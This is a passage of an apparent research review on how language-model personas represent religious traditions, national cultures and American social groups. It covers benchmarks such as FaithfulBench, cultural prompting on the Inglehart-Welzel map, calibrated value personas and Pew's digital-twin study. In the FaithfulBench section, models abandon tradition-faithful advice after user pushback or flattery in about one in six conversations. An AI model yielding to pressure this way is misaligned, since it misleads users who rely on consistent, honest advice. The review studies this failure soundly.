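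These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the researchers began with 343 questions and kept the 150 on which people and models differed most. One of the answers they print as an example of not mentioning religion also suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor", arguably a religious leader. They conclude that models bring up religion more for abstract questions than for practical troubles such as grief, but their results section lists grief among the themes where religion came up more often. Still, 8% is low for such an easy test. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) quotes Wingate as saying that models send users to parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, a rabbi or an imam.

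*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), a test of advice to Muslims, measured how often models cited the Qur'an or hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did). For dilemmas with no religious content, general-purpose models did so in at most 4% of first answers. When a line in the prompt said that the user was a practising Muslim, the figure for the same dilemmas rose to 64–98%. A religious persona will therefore almost certainly sound religious, so religious vocabulary is poor evidence that it represents the tradition faithfully.

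Models speaking in their default voice also favour some religions over others. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with prompts about a user who had belonged to one religion all their life and now felt drawn to another. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and a model judge scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). On average, the models supported joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith more than leaving them. They supported leaving atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user who felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that the organisation had "serious documented problems", and the judge gave that reply a 1.

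Israelsen and colleagues don't call this bias, because religions differ in what they demand of members and in how open they are to new ones. The results also varied between models, with Buddhism among the favoured religions for some and the disfavoured for others. But a model that plays a Jehovah's Witness has to speak for a religion it would otherwise mostly warn people about. The study didn't test whether those warnings carry over into a persona. If they do, the persona might sound more like a former member than a current one.

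### Advice to believers in eight traditions

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether models can work within a tradition. It has 555 dilemmas, each in the words of a person asking for advice. They cover Sunni Islam (140), Eastern Christianity (106), Roman Catholicism (76), Buddhism (52), Judaism (48), Taoism (48) and Protestantism (36). Another 49, based on Western secular philosophy, serve as a control. Each dilemma comes with passages from the tradition's respected texts and a note on the direction faithful advice should take.

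Five models answered every dilemma under three conditions. In the first, the prompt didn't mention the user's faith. In the second, one line said the user was a practising member of the tradition who wanted to live by it. In the third, the prompt contained a one-page guide to giving advice within that tradition. After the first answer, the user pushed back in one of six ways, such as insisting, flattering the model or misquoting a religious authority. Two model judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the advice from −1 (against the user's tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in that tradition would endorse). A competent answer that took no position the tradition would recognise scored 0.

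In one Catholic dilemma, the user makes medical decisions for their father, who is dying of pancreatic cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. Both siblings want assisted dying for him, and the family expects a decision by Friday. According to the judges' notes, faithful advice must reject assisted dying but also give real help, including palliative care. A reply that only states the Church's prohibition and recommends a priest can score no higher than 0.

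GPT-5.6 Terra met this standard at first. The one-line prompt had identified the user as a practising Catholic, and the model explained that the Church can't approve of intentionally causing death, but that this didn't mean leaving the father in agony. It also suggested calling a priest to anoint him. The Gemini judge gave it +1. The user then asked it to set the faith aside and answer "as a proxy, not a parishioner". It agreed and went through a checklist about the father's mental capacity and possible coercion, concluding that his choice would carry "very great weight" in secular ethics if he met these conditions. The same judge scored the full conversation −1.

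That second score is debatable, because the user asked for a secular answer and the model labelled its answer as secular. But the same reversal would be a clear failure in a persona. A priest would be unlikely to start giving advice from secular medical ethics because a parishioner asked him to forget about religion for a moment.

The table gives the average scores of the five models after the user had pushed back:

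| Tradition | Faith not stated | Faith stated in one line | One-page guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Secular philosophy | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

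The gap between the best and worst scores was 0.55 when the prompt didn't mention the user's faith, 0.31 with the one-line statement and 0.23 with the guide. Kadous and colleagues conclude that the models can mostly serve these believers but fail to notice when they should.

They also say that, for Catholics and Sunni Muslims who don't mention their faith, the advice on balance runs against the user's tradition. The evidence for this is thin. Both scores are so close to zero that the difference could be due to chance, and Qwen3-235B, by far the weakest of the five models, lowers both. Without it, the Catholic average would be about +0.15 and the Sunni average about +0.08.

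The improvement from the one-line statement, which was half a point for Sunni Islam, is more convincing. The effect of the guide is harder to interpret because the judges used the same guide when they scored, so models given it had seen part of the marking scheme.

The guide helped models keep to their answers. With the faith stated in one line, models gave way in about one in six of the conversations that had begun with a correct answer. Kadous and colleagues then compared pairs of replies by the same model to the same dilemma, after the user had asked it to leave religion out. In 424 pairs the model held its position only with the guide, and in 54 it did so only with the one-line statement. Replies that gave way typically kept the practical advice and dropped whatever the tradition specifically required.

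Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found a common outlook, which they call a secular therapeutic default. The models tended to treat the user's own choice as the highest good, guilt as a feeling to relieve, and religious duties as optional. One Muslim user had a weekly work meeting during Friday prayers and planned to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a separate obligation, but then told him that missing it was "a strategic choice" and his to make.

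This was an informal reading, not a systematic count, but it fits the scores. Buddhism and Taoism seldom require things a therapist would advise against, and both scored well even when the model wasn't told the user's faith. The secular control gained less than any religion from the one-line statement, as one would expect if the model's default voice already resembles a secular one.

These results are indirect evidence about personas because the prompts described the user and never told the model to be a Catholic or a Muslim. The responses were also judged against the standard of a wise companion. An ordinary Catholic in the same family might share the siblings' doubts, and a faithful persona of that person would score badly. The dilemmas are all in English and were drafted, like the judges' notes, by language models under the researchers' direction. Language models also did all the scoring.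 Experts had audited only three of the eight sets (Sunni Islam, Judaism and Roman Catholicism), each reading a sample of ten dilemmas, and all three experts co-wrote the paper.

### Knowing the texts and applying them

*JaleesBench* is the forerunner of *FaithfulBench* and supplied its 140 Sunni dilemmas. Kadous and Olsen tested eight systems on *JaleesBench*, including Ansari, an assistant for Muslims that looks up Islamic texts before answering. When the prompt didn't mention the user's faith, Ansari scored +0.48, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it runs on, scored −0.26. But when both had a one-page guide, Gemini scored +0.70 and Ansari +0.66, so looking up texts no longer gave Ansari an overall advantage.

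A model can find a relevant text and still misapply it, though the error isn't always clear. In one dilemma, a user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by falsely telling each that the other had spoken of him with affection. Ansari cited the Prophet's permission to tell a kindly untruth to make peace, and wrote the messages. It received the lowest score, on the grounds that it had misapplied the permission. Yet Muslim scholars have long disagreed about whether this permission covers outright invention or only ambiguous wording, so some might have agreed with Ansari. Scholars had not formally reviewed the dilemmas or the scores when Kadous and Olsen published them.

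Models seem weaker on detailed legal knowledge. *IslamicLegalBench* contains 718 test items based on 38 legal texts from seven schools, four Sunni and three Shi'i. The best of nine models answered 67.65% correctly and made up or misattributed material in 21.25% of its answers. Several models got less than 35% right. Giving models a few worked examples barely helped, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge rather than just misunderstanding the task.

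The models did worse on tasks that experts consider moderately difficult, such as listing the conditions of a contract, than on harder ones, such as extending a ruling by analogy. Elmahjub and colleagues say this is because analogies leave room for general reasoning, while a list of conditions is either right or wrong. A persona of a Muslim jurist could therefore argue fluently and still get basic rules of its own school wrong.

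Six of the nine models also accepted false assumptions in more than 40% of the questions designed to test this, and the worst did so in 86%. This seems to conflict with *FaithfulBench*, where a misquoted religious authority was the only kind of pressure that most models withstood. *FaithfulBench* tested mostly newer models, which may explain part of the difference. A moral dilemma also gives a model more to reason from than a question about a detail of contract law.

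A model's knowledge can also vary between schools. Elmahjub and colleagues cite FiqhQA, an earlier benchmark of Sunni rules on worship, on which GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki school. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows why an average score for "Islam" is weak evidence of how accurate a Maliki persona will be.

### Disagreement inside a tradition

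Protestants share a Bible but have no common authority on how to read it. Kadous and colleagues first wrote one set of 100 Protestant dilemmas and one guide for six families of denominations. Models given the guide averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. These scores mainly reflected how closely each denomination resembled the guide, so the researchers dropped the set.

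A model then answered 50 everyday pastoral questions seven times each, using only the authoritative texts of one tradition at a time: Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist. The concrete advice was the same across traditions on 78% of the questions. It differed only in emphasis on 6% and in substance on 16%, mainly over the use of force, oaths, and rules about the body, the calendar, money and the household. The Protestant set in *FaithfulBench* consists of 36 questions on which the traditions' advice agreed, so its scores don't measure how well models handle the disputed questions.

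If the 78% figure is right, a general "Protestant" persona could answer most everyday questions without misrepresenting any of the seven denominations. But the figure may be too high, because models from a single family wrote and compared all the answers, and a model that blurs the differences between denominations would find more agreement than there is. The disputed questions also include some that define a denomination. Mennonites, who are Anabaptists, have traditionally refused to fight in wars, so a Mennonite persona that saw no problem with military service would represent them poorly even if it answered the undisputed 78% of questions correctly.

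There is some evidence that models blur the differences between religious traditions. The Central Catholic Library's *Equivocation and Erosion* gives the abstract of a talk by Matthew Lad and Jonathan Karr, who argue from a Catholic case study that models blend diverse perspectives and so dilute distinctively Catholic beliefs. Kadous and colleagues, citing the 2026 paper by Karr, Lad and others, likewise describe distinct theological claims turning into generalised perspectives. For example, a Catholic persona might call communion a meaningful way for Christians to remember Jesus. Catholics and Baptists could both agree with that, but it leaves out the Catholic teaching that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ.

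Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, treats "tradition-flattening" as a distinct failure. Examples include answering a Catholic's question as if the person were an evangelical, or implying that a disputed question has only one faithful answer. In Chao's benchmark of 120 Christian scenarios, an answer that misrepresents a named tradition on a disputed doctrine scores at most 74 out of 100, however good the rest of it is.

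Chao tested 14 models in four conditions. They answered first without special instructions, and then with general guidance on using evidence, respecting the user's choices and recognising when someone needs human help. A third version added the user's tradition or preferences, and a fourth also asked the model to bring out real disagreements among Christians. Three model judges gave these average scores:

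| Scenarios | No instructions | General guidance | Guidance and preferences | Guidance, preferences and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 89.0 |
| 16 set within a named tradition | 87.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 89.3 |
| 44 comparing traditions | 89.8 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 |

Stating the user's tradition raised scores by about one point where it mattered most. Asking for a comparison of traditions didn't improve on general guidance, even in the scenarios about comparing them. In the comparison condition, the judges found 54 answers with invented claims about sources.

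Chao reports no overall rate of tradition-flattening, and the judges may have missed much of it. To check the judges' work, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers: a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic, an Eastern Orthodox Christian, a Presbyterian and a member of the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination. These personas gave lower scores than the judges in 92% of comparisons and found 177 cases of flattened disagreement that the judges had missed.

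This check relies on the ability being tested, since no real Baptists or Catholics had yet reviewed the answers. The five personas also agreed closely about theological quality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chao takes this as strong agreement across traditions. It could equally mean that one model gave similar scores as all five personas, which would fit Roytburg and Ippolito's finding that the model influences a text more than the persona does.

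### Doctrine and what believers think

Kadous and colleagues judge how faithful advice is by comparing it with the tradition as its own texts state it, not with the user's version of it. That makes sense when someone wants help living by their faith, but it doesn't show whether a persona resembles ordinary believers.

The two standards can give very different results. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 31% of American Catholics said that the bread and wine at Mass actually become the body and blood of Christ, and most of the others called them symbols. A hundred Catholic personas that all affirmed the Church's teaching would be perfect by the standard of doctrine, but their answers would have a total variation distance of about 0.69 from those of the American Catholics surveyed. Surveys with different wording have found much higher levels of belief, so the standard of what believers think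 also depends on how the question is worded.

Many of the Catholics who gave the symbolic answer thought it was the Church's position. A faithful set of personas would therefore need to include some who get their Church's teaching wrong, and any benchmark based on doctrine would give those personas lower scores. So developers should specify in the prompt whether the persona is to explain the teaching or to react as a parishioner would.

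Few studies compare religious personas with believers' own survey answers. Research on religion in AI is thin in general. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias, or about two dozen, address religious bias. The survey by Wingate and colleagues asked people whether they expected an answer to mention religion, not what they themselves believed.

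Large surveys of values routinely record people's religion and how often they attend services. Researchers could therefore create personas with the same mix of religion and attendance as the respondents, ask them the same questions and compare the spread of answers. Including attendance would be important because most American Catholics, for example, don't go to Mass every week, and a set of personas that all sounded like weekly churchgoers would misrepresent them.

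## Does naming a country correct a model's Western skew?

The best known of these surveys is the World Values Survey, which has asked representative samples of people about religion, family, work and politics since 1981 and now covers about 120 countries and territories. Researchers studying language models have mostly used it to compare models' answers with those of national populations. They often find a Western skew, where the models' answers are closer to those of Western populations than to those of others. Many have then tried cultural prompting, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country or culture.

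### How ten answers become a point on a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel mapped countries by their values. The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular values, which go with greater acceptance of divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

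A position on the map depends on ten survey items. Eight are questions about happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride, signing petitions, respect for authority, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indexes, one of people's political priorities and one of the qualities they want children to learn.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews, combining the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. The calculation has four steps:

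1. Turn each person's answers into numbers and standardise them: zᵢ = (aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ, where aᵢ is the answer to item i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of everyone's answers to it.
2. Multiply each zᵢ by a weight and add up the results, once for each axis. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of answers that vary most between people.
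3. Rescale the two sums, s₁ and s₂, to get the coordinates x = 1.81 s₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61 s₂ − 0.01.
4. Average the coordinates of a country's respondents to get the country's point.

A model answers the same ten items, and its answers go through the same steps, using the human means, standard deviations and weights. The model's distance from a country is the straight-line distance between their points on the map. The two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a persona can have the right position on the map and still get many individual answers wrong.

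Suppose country A lies at (−1.0, −0.8) and a model with no persona lies at (1.4, 1.0), so the distance between them is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0. If the model moves to (0.2, 0.1) when told to answer as a person from A, it is now 1.5 away, and cultural prompting has removed half of the error.

Country B lies at (1.4, 0.6), only 0.4 from the model's default position. When told to answer as a person from B, the model moves to (2.6, 2.2), which is 2.0 from B. Prompting with the country's name moved the model much closer to A but farther from B, so the average distance for the two countries hardly changed (1.7 before and 1.75 after).

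### Where models start, and what cultural prompting does

In an influential early comparison, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers to cross-national survey questions were more similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries than to those of other populations (as summarised by Ziaei, 2026, in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*). They also found that naming a country could produce stereotyped justifications, according to Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*.

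Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) introduced the term "cultural prompting" and tested the method on 107 countries and territories. They first asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as an average human being. All five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Finland's was 0.20, compared with 4.10 for Jordan's.

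The researchers then added a nationality to the prompt, as in "You are an average human being born in Thailand and living in Thailand". GPT-4o's average distance from the named country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Adding the nationality moved the model closer to the named country for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

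For the remaining 19–29% of countries, naming the country didn't help or made the match worse. With GPT-4o, the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and the distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. The default voice already resembled both countries, like country B in the example. Perhaps the model exaggerated whatever it associates with Finns, although distance alone doesn't show which way its answers moved. Closeness to the West can't be the whole explanation, because the distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94.

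The general pattern also appears in models other than OpenAI's commercial ones. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five models that anyone can download. Average distances ranged from 2.2 to 3.2 when the prompt named no country, and from 1.0 to 2.0 when it began with "You are a citizen of [country]."

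### Playing a person or predicting one

Wedgwood and colleagues tested four more recent models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 pairs of a language and a country, such as Arabic and Egypt or Spanish and Mexico, and asked each question in four ways:

- in the local language, with no country named;
- with a statement that the user comes from the country;
- with an instruction to answer as if the model came from the country (the persona);
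- with a request to predict how someone from the country would answer.

They measured the gap between the model's answer and the real distribution of answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting point was the model's answer to the plain English question, which had an average gap of between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each version reduced the gap, with negative numbers for changes in the wrong direction:

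| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The personas closed only 6–16% of the gap. This figure understates how well they did, because each model gave one answer per question, and a single answer can't match a divided population. The comparison between columns is still fair, and three of the four models did better when predicting a person's answers than when playing that person. Those three evidently had information about these countries that their persona answers didn't reflect.

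How much the models improved depended heavily on the topic. All four improved most on religion, and GPT-5.4 put the countries in roughly the right order of religiosity. Trust in institutions was much harder, and GPT-5.4 greatly overstated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. The models also improved more on countries whose answers were far from the models' defaults. Even in its best condition, prediction, GPT-5.4 reduced the gap by just 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen's answers for both countries got worse.

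### Language and occupation

Asking in the local language did little by itself, and for three of the models it slightly increased the gap. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) likewise argues that a model that can use a language doesn't necessarily represent the culture of its speakers.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of the persona. It studied JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 questions from a survey based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six dimensions such as individualism and deference to power. It answered as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas matched to them by age and gender, and with no persona.

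With no persona, the model's answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones, in both English and Arabic. Changing the persona from American to Saudi shifted the answers in the same direction as the difference between the two countries' published scores, by 87% of that difference in English and 62% in Arabic. To find out why the effect was smaller in Arabic, Asseri and Asseri paired English instructions with Arabic questions and the reverse. The smaller effect was associated mainly with the language of the questions, not that of the persona's description.

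The 87% figure leaves out movement in other directions. Someone aiming for a place 100 metres north who ends up 87 metres north and 61 metres to one side is still 62 metres away. JEV's English answers missed by a similar proportion, mostly because its Saudi personas cared less about the long term than its American ones, whereas Hofstede's scores show a small difference the other way. Those scores come from different respondents and an older survey, which may explain part of the mismatch. The study covers only one model and two nationalities.

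In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave five models personas with one of 234 occupations but no country, and placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Designers and counsellors landed near Protestant Europe, auditors and insurers gave more secular answers, and religious occupations gave more traditional ones. But nearly all of them stayed in the Western-leaning part of the map.

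So a "nurse" or an "accountant" with no stated country is likely to answer like a fairly Western one. The study has no survey data from real members of these occupations, so it can't show whether the differences between jobs are accurate. Accountants worldwide may be somewhat closer to Western values than their compatriots are, but this is unlikely to put almost every occupation in the same region.

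### Could the shifts be noise?

Two papers question whether changes like these have much to do with culture. *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (Mukherjee et al., 2024) tested four models with cultural cues and with cues that had no cultural significance, using both culturally sensitive and neutral questions. Every model except GPT-4 changed its answers significantly in all these conditions. Part of the change after "You are from Jordan" may therefore be a placebo effect that other added words would also have produced.

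*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan et al., 2025) found that a model's measured alignment with a culture varied greatly with the format of the questions. Alignment on some issues didn't predict alignment on others, and prompting models to take a cultural perspective had erratic effects.

The placebo worry is especially serious for average distances on the map. Models start near the self-expression edge, so almost any disturbance to their answers would move them towards the middle, closer to most countries. The average distance could fall even if a model had no information about the countries named.

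If these shifts were noise, they wouldn't move each persona towards its own country. A placebo effect would not easily explain why GPT-5.4 roughly ordered countries by religiosity, or why GPT-4o came within 0.36 of Jordan. Tao and colleagues also averaged their results over ten wordings of the prompt and saw no systematic effect from any one wording. Asseri and Asseri repeated their whole test in eight formats, varying the order of the options, the form of the question and the description of the persona. The difference between Saudi and American personas kept the same direction in all eight.

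That reply works much better for the direction of the shifts than for their size. Eren, Cook and colleagues used software to search for better prompts, choosing the wording on some countries and testing it on others. For Llama 4, the best wording reduced the average distance from 2.0 to 0.8. For Llama 3.3, the same procedure gave a distance of 1.35, worse than the 0.97 from simply naming the country. A figure such as "cultural prompting removes a third of the distance" therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt. The contrast between religion and trust in institutions also supports Khan and colleagues' point that success on one issue is weak evidence of success on another.

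As a control, researchers could check whether a Jordanian persona matches Jordanians' answers more closely than Finnish, Kenyan and Japanese personas do. If it doesn't, naming the country has added nothing specific to Jordan.

The multiple-choice format may hide what a model would otherwise express. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models often give neutral or safety-minded answers to direct survey questions, so it has them make concrete choices instead, such as a decision about religion in a workplace policy.

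### Too little movement and too little variety

Even if the shifts are at least partly real, the average answer usually moves only part of the way to the target. GPT-4o, for example, still had a remaining distance of 1.57. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) found that newer models' country personas also consistently fell short of the country's real position.

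Models' answers also vary less than real people's do. Tao and colleagues couldn't detect this because they asked models to answer as an average person and took one answer per prompt. Ziaei gave models descriptions of about 60 words, each based on a real respondent in one of 12 countries, then divided the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the respondents' answers. A ratio of 1 means the two sets of answers vary equally. The ratio was 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.60 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.58 for GPT-4o.

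Post-training seems to cause much of this flattening, and it affects countries unequally. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave overly varied answers, with a ratio of about 1.2 for both Western and non-Western countries. After the first stage of post-training, the ratio was 0.81 for the five Western countries and 0.43 for the other seven. Kenyan or Bangladeshi personas from such a model will tend to be flatter than Dutch ones.

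### Building personas from values

Abels and colleagues tried to correct both failures without retraining the model. Instead of relying on what it associates with the word "Ghanaian", they gave it the values of actual Ghanaians:

1. Draw a sample of real respondents from the country's World Values Survey data.
2. Take each respondent's answers to the items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and turn each answer into a short description in words. The descriptions together make up one persona.
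3. Ask the model a different survey question as that persona, and record the probability it gives to every possible answer.
4. Average these probabilities over all the personas to get a prediction for the country.
5. Widen the distributions, since they are still too narrow, but keep their averages the same.

The last step is the calibration. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature T, a setting that evens out the probabilities. But this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a second factor to cancel that pull. If pₖ is the model's probability for answer k, and rₖ is the position of that answer on the scale, the new probability is

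qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

where β is whatever value restores the original average. The sign ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a persona's probabilities for the answers 1 to 4 are 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%, so its average answer is 2.98. Raising the temperature, T, to 2 changes them to about 6%, 19%, 56% and 19%, and the average falls to 2.88. The second factor then shifts them to about 4%, 16%, 57% and 23%, which returns the average to 2.98, but the standard deviation has risen from 0.47 to 0.75. The researchers chose T for each question using the real answers to all the other questions, so the calibration never used the answers it was supposed to predict.

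The tests covered 12 models and ten countries: the United Kingdom and nine from the edges of the map. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted the country's average answers better than naming the country or describing people by age, education and similar details. The gains were largest for countries that models otherwise represent badly, such as Ghana. Adding a nationality to the values made only a modest further difference. Calibration then brought the spread of the models' answers much closer to the spread of human answers.

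Calibration needs survey data from the country, so it can extend an existing survey to new questions but can't replace a survey where none has been done. It also adds variety without adding information about who disagrees, so a calibrated set of personas may contain the right amount of dissent, but with that dissent assigned to the wrong people.

### Training on survey answers

Another approach is to train the model further on people's survey answers (fine-tuning). Three studies from September 2026 show that this can make its answers more accurate but also has drawbacks.

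Ziaei trained the model Tulu 3 on 100,000 answers to 15 questions and tested it on six other questions. After training, the model matched the individual respondent's answer 57.9% of the time, up from 49.7%, and its overall distribution of answers moved closer to the human one. However, the ratio that measures variety fell from 0.64 to 0.50. The ratio was 0.87 for Great Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria.

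Bunching can raise this kind of accuracy. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, and always giving each country's most common answer, 63.2%. Some bunching is also unavoidable when a model makes a single best guess about each person, because it will rarely guess an unusual answer. Ziaei estimated that ideal guesses based on these descriptions would still have a ratio of about 0.31. The ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya were all lower than that, so the model ignored differences between people that were present in the descriptions.

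Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned six smaller models on answers from 14 countries. Agreement with real respondents rose by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but the personas' answers differed less from country to country. On a measure of these differences, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and every fine-tuned model below 11. One version of Gemma 2 fell to 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers whichever country the persona came from.

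Targeted training can also reduce error for some groups while increasing it for others. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained the Polish model Bielik on the survey answers of the five demographic groups it represented worst, all American. They left every question about religion out of the training, then tested the model by asking how important God is in the persona's life. The error fell by an average of 16.8% for the five groups but rose by 50.2% for Chinese personas, apparently because the training had made all the personas more religious. A Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, got worse even on the Chinese groups it had trained on.

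These results cover one question and three countries, and the training method may have contributed to them. The model learned to give each group's most common answer to each question, so the answers it was trained on showed no disagreement within a group. Training on the full distribution of answers seems better, but the method matters. Ziaei rewarded another model according to how common each answer was in the country. Always giving the most common answer would earn the highest reward, and the model's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

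### Who disappears behind a country's average

Suppose half the people in the made-up country A are at (−2.0, −1.2) on the map and the other half are at (0.0, −0.4). The average is still (−1.0, −0.8). A model that puts every persona at that point has a distance of 0 from the country, even though none of the country's people are there.

One of Ziaei's test questions shows how this can happen with real answers. Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The fine-tuned model and GPT-4o both answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. The most common human answer was also 1, but the average was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria.

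Most people would prefer a chatbot to answer 1 when it speaks for itself, but a charity that used these personas to plan a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude that nobody needed persuading. Asking GPT-4o to state the likely distribution of answers, and then sampling from it, restored the variety. It also reduced the share of individuals whose answers the model got right by 12 percentage points, as expected when a model stops giving everyone the majority's answer.

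The same flattening leaves out people whose dissent is more sympathetic, such as an atheist in Jordan or a Kenyan who objects to a custom that most of her neighbours accept. Naming a country steers a model towards the majority's view, and most of the methods above score it on how well it reproduces that view. Groups within a country, such as ethnic minorities or older people, need separate tests, but national surveys often include few of their members. Czolgowski and Iyasele dropped nine of their 72 combinations of country, sex, age and education because the survey had fewer than ten respondents in each.

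## Do personas of social groups answer surveys as those groups do?

Researchers have mostly tested personas of American groups, because large American surveys record each respondent's age, sex, race, education, income and party. They usually compare the personas' answers to multiple-choice questions with the answers of the groups' real members.

### Early comparisons

Santurkar and colleagues ran such a test in 2023, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built a question set, OpinionQA, from surveys of the American Trends Panel, a group of people the Pew Research Center polls regularly. According to *Speak vs. Know*, the models over-represented the views of some groups and under-represented those of others. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers told the models which group to speak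 for. *Speak vs. Know* cites three later papers, the most recent from 2026, for much the same conclusion, that personas can narrow these gaps but don't close them.

The multiple-choice format may explain part of these early results. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo et al., 2024) found that the survey answers of 39 models depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. After correction for this, the models tended to give every option about the same probability. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If 52% of one group and 80% of another favour a policy, a model that picks at random between yes and no looks much closer to the first group, though its answers contain no information about either.

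Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo personas with demographic and political traits and had it rate its feelings towards various social and political groups. They compared these ratings with people's ratings in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The overall averages were very similar, but the personas' ratings varied less than people's did, and the averages for particular kinds of respondents were less accurate. Estimates of how feelings depend on traits such as age or education would often lead to different conclusions if they were based on the personas' ratings instead of the human ones.

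Too little variation also makes a survey look more precise than it is. If the personas' ratings have half the standard deviation of real people's ratings, the usual formula gives a margin of error half as wide, as if the researchers had interviewed four times as many people.

### The Pew study

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), its own test of whether AI-generated survey data can reproduce the results of high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues used digital twins, which are personas each built from detailed data about one real person. Their answer was "not really", as the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Pew's reputation rests on interviewing people, and it says it believes speaking to the public is essential, but other studies have found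 similar problems.

A model that overstated liberal views could produce larger errors for both groups. Most Black Americans vote Democratic, but many hold moderate or conservative views on social questions, so a model that gave them the opinions of a typical liberal would often be wrong.

*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twins also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to portray some answers as nearly universal. Both errors can occur when a model gives each twin the most likely answer for its group. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a proposal. If every twin gives its party's most likely answer, all the Democratic twins will support the proposal and all the Republican twins will oppose it, so a 30-point gap becomes a 100-point gap.

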